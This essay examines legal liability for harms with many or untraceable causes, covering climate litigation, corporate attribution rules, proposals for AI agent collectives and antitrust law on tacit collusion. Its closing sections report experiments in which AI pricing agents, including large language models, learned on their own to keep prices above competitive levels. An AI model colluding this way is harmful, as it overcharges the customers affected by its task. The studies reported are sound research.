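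A similar rule might work for some harms from AI agents. If an untraceable agent wipes a hospital's records, and ten companies sell agents that could have done it, a court could divide the damages among the companies that were careless. But sales were a fair measure of risk for DES because the pills were interchangeable, and AI agents are not. A company with 30% of the market and excellent safeguards may have created less risk than one with 3% and no safeguards, so a court would need a measure of each product's harmful behavior.

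The five-firm race differs from the hunting case because a court could know every fact about every firm and still find no but-for cause. The injured hunter lacked only one fact, whose pellet hit him. Courts could use the approaches in *Summers*, *Sindell* and *Fairchild* to divide liability among the firms, but they would need something like the NESS test to explain why the firms should be liable at all.

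### From Los Angeles smog to the climate

*Diamond v. General Motors* (1971) showed the limits of the courts' generosity to plaintiffs. Roger Diamond sued 293 named companies and public bodies over the smog in Los Angeles, on behalf of the county's more than 7 million residents. He wanted billions of dollars in damages and an order to stop the pollution. He argued that the existing pollution rules were too weak, not that anyone had broken them. The California Court of Appeal refused to hear the case as a class action or to consider the order. It pointed out that shutting the defendants down would cut off goods and services the residents depended on, and that Diamond was asking judges to do what elected representatives had declined to do.

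A lawsuit over the gradual replacement of human workers and officials by AI would get much the same answer. The claimants would be customers of the firms they were suing, the firms would mostly have obeyed the law, and the court order sought would amount to a new economic policy.

Climate litigation is the most serious attempt so far to overcome *Diamond*. It has an advantage over the five-firm example because climate damage has no single threshold. Each extra tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet slightly, so removing one company's emissions changes the result, if only by a little.

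Scientists can now estimate how much a single company's emissions add to climate losses. They start with the emissions from the company's operations and products, then run a climate model with and without them. They use other models to estimate how the difference in temperature affects heatwaves or floods, and what losses result. Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin did this in *Carbon Majors and the Scientific Case for Climate Liability* (2025) and estimated that emissions linked to Chevron very likely caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion in losses from extreme heat between 1991 and 2020. The range is wide because uncertainty builds up at each step. The method applies but-for causation to an amount of harm rather than to a single event.

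A German court has accepted part of this reasoning. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, lives below a glacial lake that threatens to flood his town. He asked the energy company RWE to pay about €17,000 towards flood defences, in line with its share of the world's industrial emissions, which his lawyers eventually put at 0.38%. A lower court dismissed the claim in 2016, partly because the danger would exist even without RWE's emissions. In *Lliuya v. RWE* (2025), the first ruling of its kind in Europe, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm rejected that objection and held that a large emitter can in principle be liable for its share of a danger on another continent. It still dismissed the claim, because its experts put the chance of a flood reaching Lliuya's house within 30 years at about 1%.

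Some American states have tried to address this problem through legislation. Vermont passed the first climate superfund law in May 2024, and New York followed later that year. New York's law applied to fossil fuel companies responsible for more than a billion tons of greenhouse gases between 2000 and 2024. It made them strictly liable for a proportional share of a $75 billion fund (Mondaq, *Federal Court Holds New York’s Climate Superfund Law Preempted By CAA*, 2026). A company with 4% of the covered emissions would have paid $3 billion over 25 years, without anyone having to prove that its oil contributed to a particular flood.

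Two federal judges struck down the New York law, on August 31 and September 23, 2026. Both held that the federal Clean Air Act displaces it. New York argued that it was only seeking payment for past emissions, not regulating future ones, but the first judge thought this made no difference (Dechert, *New York Climate Superfund Law Struck Down As Federally Preempted*, 2026). The state appealed both decisions on October 23 (Legal 500, *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions*, 2026). A challenge to Vermont's law is also pending, and 13 other states considered similar laws in 2026 (Mother Jones, *A federal judge just killed New York's $75 billion climate bill*, 2026).

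These defeats concern which government may pass such a law, and Congress would not face the same obstacle. Neither judge rejected dividing a bill by share of emissions as a way to deal with causation, but the question remains open. The first judge left several constitutional objections undecided, including one based on due process, according to Mondaq's *U.S. District Court Strikes New York Climate Change Superfund Act* (2026).

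The U.S. Supreme Court may soon decide how far states can still go in imposing liability for climate change. On October 5 it heard *Suncor Energy v. Boulder County*, in which a Colorado city and county are suing ExxonMobil and Suncor. One justice has withdrawn, and a 4–4 tie would let the claim proceed, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*. The Court could also decide that it is too early to rule. It had still not issued a decision on November 20, when *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026) discussed what the decision could mean for New York.

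Boulder says its case is about the companies misleading the public on the dangers of fossil fuels, not about emissions. Its lawyer told the justices that it wants the companies to pay for some of the damage and isn't trying to reduce emissions. Even liberal justices wondered whether the effect would be any different, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026). The argument has worked better in Oregon, where Multnomah County is seeking $51 billion over the deadly heat of 2021. In November a judge there rejected 20 of the defendants' 21 arguments for dismissal and treated the claim as being about lies told to Oregonians, according to Capital Chronicle's *Oregon judge allows Multnomah County climate lawsuit against fossil fuel giants*.

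Basing the claim on the companies' deception is sensible, because a lie can be traced to the company that told it even when the smog can't be traced to any one company. But the county must then also prove that the public would have burned less fuel if it had known the truth, before connecting the extra fuel to the heat. The strategy also doesn't work against companies that told the truth.

A case like this would be much harder to build about an unplanned loss of control. Emissions are measured in tonnes, and a tonne from one company does the same damage as a tonne from another. Human influence over an economy has no comparable unit, and no one has a model that can simulate the last ten years without a particular AI company. A legislature could still charge companies by some rough measure, such as computing power or revenue, but the charge would be a tax rather than an estimate of how much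 harm each company caused.

### A proof that responsibility can go missing

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, go further and argue that for some groups of humans and AI agents, no acceptable division of responsibility exists, however good the evidence. They give each participant a share of responsibility for an outcome and lay down four axioms that the shares must satisfy:

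1. Attributability. A participant can have a share only if their action changed the probability of the outcome.
2. Foreseeability bound. A participant's share can't be larger than the probability they could have given to the outcome when they acted.
3. Non-vacuity. At least one participant must have a share above some minimum.
4. Completeness. The shares must add up to exactly 100%.

The theorem applies to groups with a feedback cycle that includes at least one human and one AI agent. In one example, a diagnostic system passes its findings to a system that recommends treatment, a physician reviews the recommendation, and the physician's updates go back to the diagnostic system. Some outcomes then depend only on how these three adjust to one another.

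The other ingredient in Tibebu and Shemtaga's argument is autonomy, which they calculate by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is how often the agent acts in ways its human supervisor wouldn't approve, and the second is how much of what the agent believes can't be inferred from the supervisor's beliefs. They argue that nobody in the cycle, including the AI agents, can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*, where *a* is the autonomy of the least autonomous AI agent in the cycle, because everyone's prediction depends on an agent that is partly unpredictable.

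The first axiom allows only the *n* members of the cycle to have a share. The second limits each share to 1 − *a*, so the total is at most *n*(1 − *a*). The fourth requires the shares to total 1, which is impossible when *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, the horizon in the title. For three members, this threshold is about 0.667. If *a* is 0.7, each member can have at most 30%, so the total is at most 90% and at least 10% is left unassigned. The contradiction does not depend on the third axiom.

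The hospital example scores 0.175, well below the threshold, while a trading firm with eight AI agents scores 0.621, close to it. Tibebu and Shemtaga chose these values rather than measuring them in real systems. They also generated 3,000 artificial groups, which behaved as the theorem predicts, but acknowledge that this tests only whether the model is consistent. If humans review the AI's output and there is no feedback, the theorem doesn't apply at any level of autonomy. Above the threshold, Tibebu and Shemtaga say, audits and oversight boards can't close the gap unless these measures also make the agents less autonomous.

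The weak point is the second axiom. Suppose a man drops a brick from a motorway bridge, believing there is a 5% chance that it will hit a car, and it does. The axiom caps his share at 5%. Nobody else did anything, so the remaining 95% is assigned to no one, even though the case involves no AI or feedback cycle. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that an acceptable division always exists below their threshold, but their proof assumes that the participants' foresight adds up to at least 100%, which excludes this case. No court would reduce the man's damages by 95%. In negligence, a defendant is liable only if the harm was foreseeable, but a liable defendant normally pays for the whole loss.

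Tibebu and Shemtaga base the first axiom on the NESS test, but their formula compares the probability of the outcome with and without the participant's action, which is the but-for test. All five racing firms score zero on it, although each could foresee the harm. The theorem assumes that anyone who can foresee an outcome to any degree also has some effect on it, so it doesn't cover races in which one firm's restraint makes no difference.

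The threshold rises with the number of actors, from 0.5 for a cycle of two to 0.9 for a cycle of ten. Responsibility therefore becomes easier to allocate as more actors are involved, because each can bear a little more of it, whereas Thompson worried that it becomes harder.

Existing liability rules violate at least one of the axioms. Strict liability violates the second, because a manufacturer can owe the full cost of an injury it could not have predicted. The manufacturer can then be liable for the missing 10% as well as the rest.

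Joint and several liability most obviously violates the fourth axiom. If three firms each owe the whole loss, their shares add up to 300%, although the victim can collect only once. But changing the total would not be enough, because the difficulty in the theorem is that the shares are too small. Joint liability avoids this problem by also violating the second axiom, charging a firm for far more than it could foresee. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention joint liability as a precedent for their proposed replacement for individual shares.

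Market-share liability violates the first axiom because a drug company pays a woman who was probably never exposed to its pills. It also violates the fourth when the companies in court sold only part of the total supply of the drug and each pays only its own share, as in California. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that their result no longer holds if the first axiom requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome.

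A conflict remains between accounting for all of a harm and matching each person's share to what they individually caused and foresaw. The second aim is closer to how people think about punishment. Criminal law has never required that all of a harm be accounted for, so a prosecutor can convict one person for what that person did and leave the rest unassigned.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, are more hopeful about tracing responsibility through AI systems. They propose that courts draw a graph of how developers, deployers, users and AI agents influenced one another, and look for evidence of human fault in how each AI system works. A system's safety features, for example, would help to show how much care its makers took. This could be very useful when a user gives one agent a vague instruction and it creates a dozen others that break the law, because the human choices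 involved are hard to see. It would help less in the five-firm race, where those choices are already visible. The graph would have an arrow from every firm to the harm, and removing any one arrow would not change the result.

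## Holding a company liable for what no single employee did

Tracing who influenced whom is more useful inside a company, because the law can hold the company liable as a single defendant for what many people did. But a company has no mind of its own, so a court must first decide whose acts and knowledge count as the company's, using what lawyers call an attribution rule. The responsible-officer doctrine in food law works in the opposite direction, starting with the company's violation and holding an officer liable for it.

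It is easy to attribute a strict liability offence to a company, such as selling a system without running certain tests, because nobody has to prove what the company knew. Attribution becomes difficult when the offence requires knowledge and that knowledge is spread across different employees.

Suppose a company supplies software that controls how much chlorine goes into a town's water. An engineer knows that if the software loses its sensor signal, it keeps using the last reading. A buyer knows that the new sensors switch off for 20 minutes every night to recalibrate. An account manager knows that the town no longer staffs its waterworks at night. None of these facts is alarming by itself, and the three employees have never discussed them. Together they mean that for 20 minutes every night the software doses the water using an old reading, with nobody there to notice a problem. One night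 it adds far too much chlorine, and hundreds of people fall ill. Suppose too that it is a crime to supply such a system knowing that it is dangerous.

### One guilty employee

American federal law has the simplest rule, known as *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). A company is guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and intends, at least partly, to benefit the company.

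The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). The railway's published rate for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds, but its traffic managers agreed to refund 5 cents. They wanted to stop a Detroit dealer from shipping the sugar by water and to help the dealer meet severe competition. Federal law banned such refunds and treated an employee's act as the railway's own. The trial court fined the assistant traffic manager $6,000 and the company $108,000.

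The railway objected that the fine took money from shareholders who had done nothing wrong. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, pointing out that corporations carried on most of the country's interstate commerce. It refused to exempt them from punishment on the basis of an old doctrine that a corporation could not commit a crime.

The rule can be harsh on a careful company. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at an Oregon hotel threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a fund for attracting conventions. The hotel's managers testified that this violated company policy and that they had told the agent not to do it. A federal appeals court upheld the company's conviction anyway.

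Yet the same rule does not make the water company liable. It makes an employer liable for a single employee's crime, and none of the three employees committed one, because none of them knew that the system was dangerous.

### The directing mind

British courts traditionally treated only the people who represented a company's "directing mind and will", mainly its directors, as the company itself. In *Tesco Supermarkets v. Nattrass* (1972), a shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price, but an assistant had put out packs at the normal price and the shop manager failed to notice. Tesco could avoid liability if it had taken proper care and the mistake was the fault of "another person". The House of Lords held that the manager, who ran one shop among hundreds, was "another person" and not the company.

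The result favoured large companies. The owner of a single shop who overcharges customers is the directing mind of the business, whereas a director of a supermarket chain may never learn of overcharging in one of its shops. According to Mondaq's *The UK Crime & Policing Act 2026*, the document trail often did not reach board members or implicated only junior staff. Even a chief executive might not count as the directing mind. In 2018 the High Court refused to reinstate charges against Barclays over money it had raised from Qatar during the financial crisis, partly because the board had not given the chief executive full authority over the deal.

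The water company would be even less likely to be held liable under this test, because the engineer's knowledge would not count as the company's even if the engineer had known all three facts and understood the danger.

### Adding up what employees know

The First Circuit, an American federal appeals court, came closer to solving the problem in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). Banks had to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a single teller between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after receiving a grand jury subpoena. McDonough and two former head tellers went free, but the jury convicted the bank on 31 counts, and the First Circuit upheld the verdict.

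The trial judge told the jurors to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what all its employees knew. If one employee saw the cash leave and another knew the reporting rule, the bank counted as knowing both. The appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that companies routinely divide a task into parts and should not escape a duty by doing so.

The prosecutor also had to prove that the bank broke the rule wilfully. Adding up facts doesn't create an intent to break the law, so the court let the jury consider how the bank had treated its duties. A company can act wilfully through "flagrant organizational indifference" to its legal obligations, as LexPlug's summary, *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.*, puts it.

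This rule comes closer than the previous two to making the water company liable, because it treats the company as knowing all three facts. It is less clear whether the company also counts as knowing that the system was dangerous. The bank's combined facts almost amounted to the offence, but someone at the water company would still have had to work out what its facts implied, and nobody did.

Hindsight also makes the company seem to have known more than it did. If each of its 1,000 employees knows a different relevant fact, there are about 166 million possible sets of three facts. After the accident the prosecutor knows which set matters, but beforehand the company would have had to find it. Not all American courts have accepted adding up employees' knowledge. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to let the government prove a contractor's knowledge in a civil fraud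 case by combining what different employees knew. The case for adding up knowledge is strongest when the law already required a company to bring particular facts together, as it did with the banks.

### The way a company works

Australia's federal *Criminal Code* of 1995 lets a prosecutor prove a company's fault from its culture, without identifying a guilty person at the top. A company has the required intention, knowledge or recklessness if it authorised or permitted the offence, even tacitly. A prosecutor can prove this by showing that the company had a culture that encouraged or tolerated breaking the relevant law, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey that law. "Culture" includes policies, rules, attitudes and ordinary practice, and the culture of a single department can count.

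For crimes of negligence, the code goes further and lets a court combine the conduct of any number of employees, even if none of them was negligent. Evidence of negligence can include a failure to provide adequate systems for passing information to the people who need it, which is almost exactly how the water company failed.

A charge of knowingly supplying a dangerous system is harder to prove. The prosecutor would need evidence about why the three employees never talked, for example that the company had abolished its safety meetings to save time or that managers had punished people who delayed a sale. If the company held good safety meetings and the facts never came up, there would be little basis for blaming its culture.

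Holding a company liable for its culture is sensible in principle, but a jury has to judge something vague. Large companies have written policies telling staff to obey the law, so the prosecutor must prove that the real practice was different. Australian prosecutors have seldom relied on the culture provisions, so there is little evidence of how well they work.

Britain applies a similar idea to deaths. Under a 2007 Act, an organisation commits corporate manslaughter if the way it manages its activities causes a death and is a gross breach of its duty of care. Senior management must have played a substantial part in the failure, but no individual has to be guilty. Police have considered this offence in their investigation of the Grenfell Tower fire. If the chlorine had killed someone, the water company could face the same charge if its failure met the Act's conditions.

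### Britain's new rule for senior managers

Parliament has in practice replaced the directing-mind test for most purposes. Since 29 June 2026, under section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, an organisation commits any offence that one of its senior managers commits while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is anyone, whatever their job title, who plays a significant role in managing the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to manage them.

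Since December 2023, a version of this test had applied only to economic crimes such as fraud and bribery. The new Act repeals that version and extends the test to all offences. CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) gives the example of a senior manager who authorises hacking to gather intelligence about a competitor. Both the company and the manager would be guilty under computer misuse law.

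Section 250 is in some ways stricter than the American rule. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) points out that the manager doesn't have to intend any benefit to the company. If a finance director defrauds the company, prosecutors could in theory charge the company even though it was the victim. Good compliance procedures are no defence, although they may lead prosecutors not to bring a case. The section also covers companies incorporated abroad, which include most of the leading AI developers. A company is not liable if all the conduct took place outside the United Kingdom and the company would not have been guilty had it acted itself.

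But one senior manager must still have committed the offence, with every mental element it requires. The new rule widens the group of people whose crimes count against the company, but it doesn't let a prosecutor combine what several people knew to establish a crime. Even if all three of the water company's employees were senior managers, the rule would not make the company liable, because none of them is guilty of an offence.

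This is a serious gap because, as CMS observes, senior managers very rarely commit a crime outright. Prosecutors had brought no proceedings under the 2023 version by July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026). This may be partly because complex investigations take a long time.

The definition may also work badly for companies run by AI. A senior manager must be an "individual", which in law means a human being, so an AI system that runs a division is not a senior manager, however many decisions it makes. Prosecutors would have to find a human who still plays a significant role and has committed the offence. As a company delegates more of its management to AI, fewer people remain whose conduct could make it guilty under section 250.

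### Failing to prevent a crime

British law can also hold a company liable even if no senior person was involved. Under the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, a large organisation is guilty of failing to prevent fraud if an employee, agent or other associate commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. The prosecution does not have to prove that the directors knew. The company has a defence if it can prove that it had reasonable prevention procedures, or that it was reasonable to have none.

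The fraud offence took effect on 1 September 2025. It covers organisations that meet at least two of three conditions: more than £36 million in turnover, more than £18 million in assets and more than 250 employees. Parliament had created similar offences in 2010 for bribery and in 2017 for helping others to evade tax. Mondaq's *One Year On* (2026) reports that enforcement of the fraud offence was limited in its first year.

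The defence makes this offence fairer than the American rule, because a company that tried properly to stop the fraud can be acquitted. It also gives companies a reason to look for fraud risks in advance. But the offence, like section 250, does not cover the water company, because somebody must have committed a fraud and the three employees were honest.

A legislature could remove that condition and make it an offence to fail to prevent a dangerous release, with the same defence for reasonable precautions. The company would then have to explain why nobody had put the three facts together. In Britain, Parliament would have to pass a new law to do this, because the 2023 Act lets ministers add to its list of frauds only offences of dishonesty, offences similar to those already listed and certain money-laundering offences.

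### Choosing the responsible person in advance

Thompson proposed remedying many-hands failures by appointing named overseers after a disaster, whereas Britain's financial regulators require firms to name the responsible managers beforehand. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it, a regulator can penalise the manager.

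Some lawyers now use almost the same name for section 250 as for the financial regime, but the two work differently. Section 250 makes a company guilty of a crime its manager committed, whereas under the financial regime a breach by the company leads to scrutiny of what the named manager did. The criminal-law definition also covers a wider group of managers than the one in financial services legislation, according to Clifford Chance's *Crime and Policing Bill summary table* (2026).

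The failure at TSB, a British bank, shows how the regime can deal with scattered knowledge. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly. Regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 one of the regulators also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that the bank supervised its main contractor properly, including by checking whether the contractor was ready for the move. He could be fined without having known that the system would fail, because he was responsible for finding out.

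If the water company had to name a manager responsible for the safety of its systems, that person could not simply say that nobody had reported the danger, because the regulator would ask what the manager had done to bring such facts together. Naming a manager deals with the three-employee problem better than adding up the employees' knowledge after the accident, because the manager knows about the duty in time to act on it.

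Placing the duty on a named manager can also create a scapegoat. A company may name someone who has the title but neither the budget nor the power to stop a release. The duty is fair only if the authority comes with it. If the manager took every reasonable step and still nobody put together what different employees knew, nobody is personally at fault, though the company might still have to pay on some other basis.

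### Is a company really an agent?

The shareholders' complaint in the railway case raises the question of whether a company is anything more than its owners. If it is not, punishing the company when no employee did wrong might seem to mean punishing innocent owners. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can make judgements that are not simply those of its members.

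The water company's board can illustrate their argument. Three directors agree that the company should release the system only if both the sensors and the software are reliable:

| | Are the sensors reliable? | Is the software reliable? | Should the company release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

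If the board votes on each component and then applies its rule, it releases a system that two of its three directors think is unsafe. If it votes directly on the release, it refuses to sell a system whose parts it has officially found reliable. A company that has to justify its decisions to customers and courts can't keep contradicting itself. It therefore needs a procedure that sometimes overrides what most directors think, which makes the decision the company's in a way that it isn't Director B's.

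List and Pettit think that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes. A well-organised company can meet all three conditions. List and Pettit also give the practical reason that if only individuals could be at fault, people could arrange an organisation so that it did harm while each member stayed blameless.

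Directors B and C are arguably not so innocent, because each could see that the procedure was about to release a system they thought unsafe, and either could have objected. That is a good reason to keep individual liability alongside the company's, but it doesn't help with the three employees, who had no such warning. For the courts' purposes, it is enough that a company can receive information, change its procedures and pay a fine, so they don't need to settle whether it has a mind in any deep sense.

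### Treating groups of AI agents like firms

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply the idea to AI in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They think very general AI abilities may first appear in a network of specialised agents, with no single agent having all of them. One agent might search for company filings, another extract the figures and another analyse them, while a coordinating agent writes the report. If the report causes harm, there may be no single agent that is fully responsible for it.

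One proposal is that the law could treat a collective of agents as it treats a firm, with one legal entity answering for the whole. Its proponents cite List and Pettit, and regard company law as evidence that the problem is tractable. Company law can hold employees liable along with the firm, though the proponents describe it as holding the firm liable instead. In the railway case, the court convicted both the company and the assistant traffic manager. Copying company law faithfully would therefore also leave the people behind the agents liable for their own faults.

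Unlike a temporary group of agents, a company also has a registered name, accounts and usually some property, and it normally still exists when the claimant sues. The group that wrote the financial report may last ten minutes. Its members may be copies of one model that are also working in a hundred other groups, and as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, agents can be deleted and started again. A court would have trouble identifying which group it was judging.

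Their proposals would partly fix this. Every agent, including those created by other agents, would carry an identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity. An agent would also have to deposit a bond before taking on high-consequence tasks, and would forfeit the bond if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently.

The bond only deters the group if it is large enough. Suppose a job earns 4 and has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 100. The expected harm is 10, so nobody should take the job. But if the bond is 10, the group expects to lose only 1, so it profits from taking the job. The bond would have to exceed 40 to deter the group, and be larger still if the overseer sometimes missed the fault.

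If the bond is too small and the collective has no other assets, the collective is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay what it owes and the threat of damages doesn't deter it. Making the collective a legal entity could then leave victims worse off, because an owner who would otherwise have had to pay could point to the collective as the proper defendant. The identifiers are probably the more valuable part of the scheme, because they lead back to people and companies with money. If they work, a court may rarely need to treat the agents as an entity.

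### Where the company ends

Every attribution rule fails if the knowledge in the water case is split among separate organisations. Suppose the engineer works for the software company, only the sensor manufacturer knows the buyer's fact, and only the town knows about the empty waterworks. The facts and the danger are the same, but a court can't add up what the three organisations know, because they have no common employer to which the knowledge could belong and no board that should have brought it together. The claimant would have to show that one of them had its own duty to ask questions or give a warning.

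The five AI firms that race to release their systems are even further from being a company. They have no directing mind, no employee who acts on behalf of all five, and no common bank account from which to pay a fine. The test in Australian law is whether a particular company maintained a bad culture, and nobody maintains whatever culture of haste the industry may have. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish groups of agents that act together like a firm from agents that only trade with one another, as people do in financial markets. Their comparison with company law fits only the groups that act like a firm.

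Suppose the five firms merged. Their hurrying would still earn 20 and cost the public 100, but a single board would decide for all of them. If the merged company had to pay for the harm, it would let only two divisions hurry, which would earn 8 and hurt nobody. The separate firms can't choose that plan, because no one has the authority to tell three of them to wait. Competition authorities would have good reasons to block the merger, since it would leave customers with a single supplier.

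The markets that Tomašev and colleagues want to build would have an operator, which is closer to a board. The operator would admit the agents, hold their bonds and halt trading if it became dangerous, so the law could give the operator duties and punish it for neglecting them. Nobody has that role in the race between AI developers. A trade association may have directors and a bank account, but it usually can't order its members to delay a product. To treat the five firms as a group, a prosecutor would normally have to show that they had agreed to act together.

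## Proving an agreement when competitors only react to one another

Competition law has more experience with this requirement than any other field. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American statute of 1890, bans every "contract, combination … or conspiracy" that unreasonably restrains trade, and courts read these words as requiring an agreement. Competitors who agree to fix their prices are guilty whether or not prices rise, and their managers can go to prison. But it is not illegal for competitors to keep prices high merely by reacting to one another, which economists call tacit collusion.

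Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and their owners have never spoken. Each station sells 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents a litre, earning €100 a day. The first owner raises the price by 10 cents, and the second sees the new price and matches it. If drivers have nowhere else to go, each station now earns €200 a day. Either owner could cut the price by 5 cents, take all the customers and earn €300 a day, but once the other matched the cut, each would earn €150 a day. If matching takes a day, the owner who cuts first gains €100 once and loses €50 every day afterwards. If it takes ten minutes, that owner gains almost nothing before the losses begin. Both owners therefore leave their prices alone, and drivers pay an extra €200 a day in total.

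A driver who sued would have to show more than matching prices, because firms with similar costs and customers often make the same decision independently. The Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment* (2026) lists the main "plus factors" that can support an inference of agreement: a motive to conspire, behaviour that would make no sense for a firm that was competing, and evidence of an actual conspiracy. But the first two prove little when there are only a few sellers. Both station owners have a motive, and both are passing up the chance to take the other's customers, but two owners watching each other's price signs would do that without an agreement.

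### Turner and Posner on the missing agreement

Donald Turner, a law professor who later ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, defended the agreement requirement in a 1962 article. He argued that a seller who considers how a rival will respond acts as rationally as a wheat farmer who takes the market price as given, so it is odd to call only the seller a conspirator. He also saw no workable order that a court could give the seller. Nobody can obey an order to ignore a rival's price, and an order to charge the competitive price would turn the judge into a price regulator. Turner preferred to break up the dominant firms in industries where sellers price this way.

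Richard Posner, then also a law professor, replied in 1969 that having few sellers does not make high prices inevitable. One seller has to choose to raise the price, and the others have to choose to follow. Posner compared the price rise to a contract offer and matching it to an acceptance. If the law punished such conduct, firms would have a reason to stop, just as members of an ordinary cartel do. Courts could infer the agreement from economic evidence, such as market shares that hardly move for years or price rises that costs don't explain.

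The courts have mostly sided with Turner. The Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair methods of competition" without proving an agreement, and it ordered makers of a lead additive for petrol to stop practices such as announcing price rises well in advance. A federal appeals court overturned the order in 1984 because the commission had not shown that the practices were collusive or that the companies lacked ordinary business reasons for them. Posner also changed his mind. As a federal judge in 2015, he wrote the opinion rejecting a price-fixing claim against text-messaging companies, and said in it that tacit collusion is legal.

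Turner's objection about remedies is much weaker for the five AI firms that hurry their releases. A judge can't sensibly order a station owner to ignore a rival's price sign across the road, but could easily order a company to finish a list of tests whatever its rivals do. Posner's theory, however, fits the race badly. A station owner who raises the price hopes the other will follow, but an AI firm that hurries doesn't hope its rivals will hurry too. Its haste is not an offer to them, so even a court that accepted Posner's original argument would not find an agreement to race.

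### When software sets the price

Pricing software makes tacit collusion easier because it can match a price cut within minutes. Economists have also found that it can arrive at high prices that no one intended.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested pricing programs that used Q-learning, an old method in which a program tries out prices and gradually comes to favour those that earned most. Pairs of these programs typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that two firms could make by pricing as a monopoly instead of competing. When the experimenters forced one program to cut its price, the other cut too, and then both gradually returned to the high price. However, the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, which few real businesses could carry out.

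Language models need far less practice, as Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds, and ran this 21 times for each version of the instructions. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion, and the agents couldn't communicate. Prices still rose quickly above the competitive level. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, notes that the size of the effect depended on wording that seemed harmless, and that the agents' written plans show a concern about price wars. A manager could therefore unknowingly make collusion more likely by rewording a prompt.

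The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Assad and colleagues (2024) found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one had. No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. The result fits the experiments well, but it can't show whether the programs learned to avoid price cuts or simply matched them faster than a person would.

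In most of the experiments, every seller ran the same program. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when sellers differ. Two patient agents built on the model DeepSeek-R1 set prices about 22% above the competitive level. When one of the two cared only about immediate profit, the increase was about 10%, and when one could see less of its rival's past prices, it was about 7%. In the petrol station example, an owner who is selling up tomorrow does better by cutting the price today, and an owner who can't see the sign across the road can't punish a cut. The number of sellers also mattered. With patient agents, the increase rose from about 22% with two sellers to 36% with three, then fell to 11% with four and 3% with five.

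Differences between sellers don't always help customers, though. Keppo and colleagues found that a larger and a smaller version of the same model colluded almost as strongly as two equals, with the larger one leading. Lee tested markets of four sellers, using cheap models from four companies. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. When all four used GPT, prices drifted so high that they captured none. Mixing the models did not reliably reduce collusion. Only markets with one seller using each model colluded significantly less than the average single-model market, and adding Gemini tended to push prices up.

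In Lee's laboratory markets, Gemini opened with the highest prices but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek when it shared a market with them, because they priced a few cents lower. This is Lee's most awkward result for the law, because a court looking for a ringleader would pick the firm that raised the price, which gained less from it than the firms that followed. The customers were invented and Lee kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so the percentages may not carry over to real shops. But no firm in these markets agreed to anything, and under present American law none would be liable.

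### Shared software in court

Lawyers have had more evidence to use when competitors buy software from the same company, because each has at least signed a contract with that company. They describe the arrangement as a wheel. The software company is the hub, its customers are the spokes, and the rim is an agreement among the customers, without which there is no price-fixing conspiracy between competitors.

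The Ninth Circuit decided the first such appeal, *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* (2025). Several Las Vegas hotels had adopted Cendyn's pricing program at different times over about a decade, and the guests who sued alleged that Cendyn's customers accepted its recommendations 90% of the time. The guests had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed among themselves, so the appeal concerned only each hotel's separate contract with Cendyn. The court held that these contracts did not restrain competition, even if each hotel knew that its rivals used the program. It compared the program to a market research firm that several hotels hire, whose advice may lead them all to charge more but leaves each as keen as before to win customers from the others.

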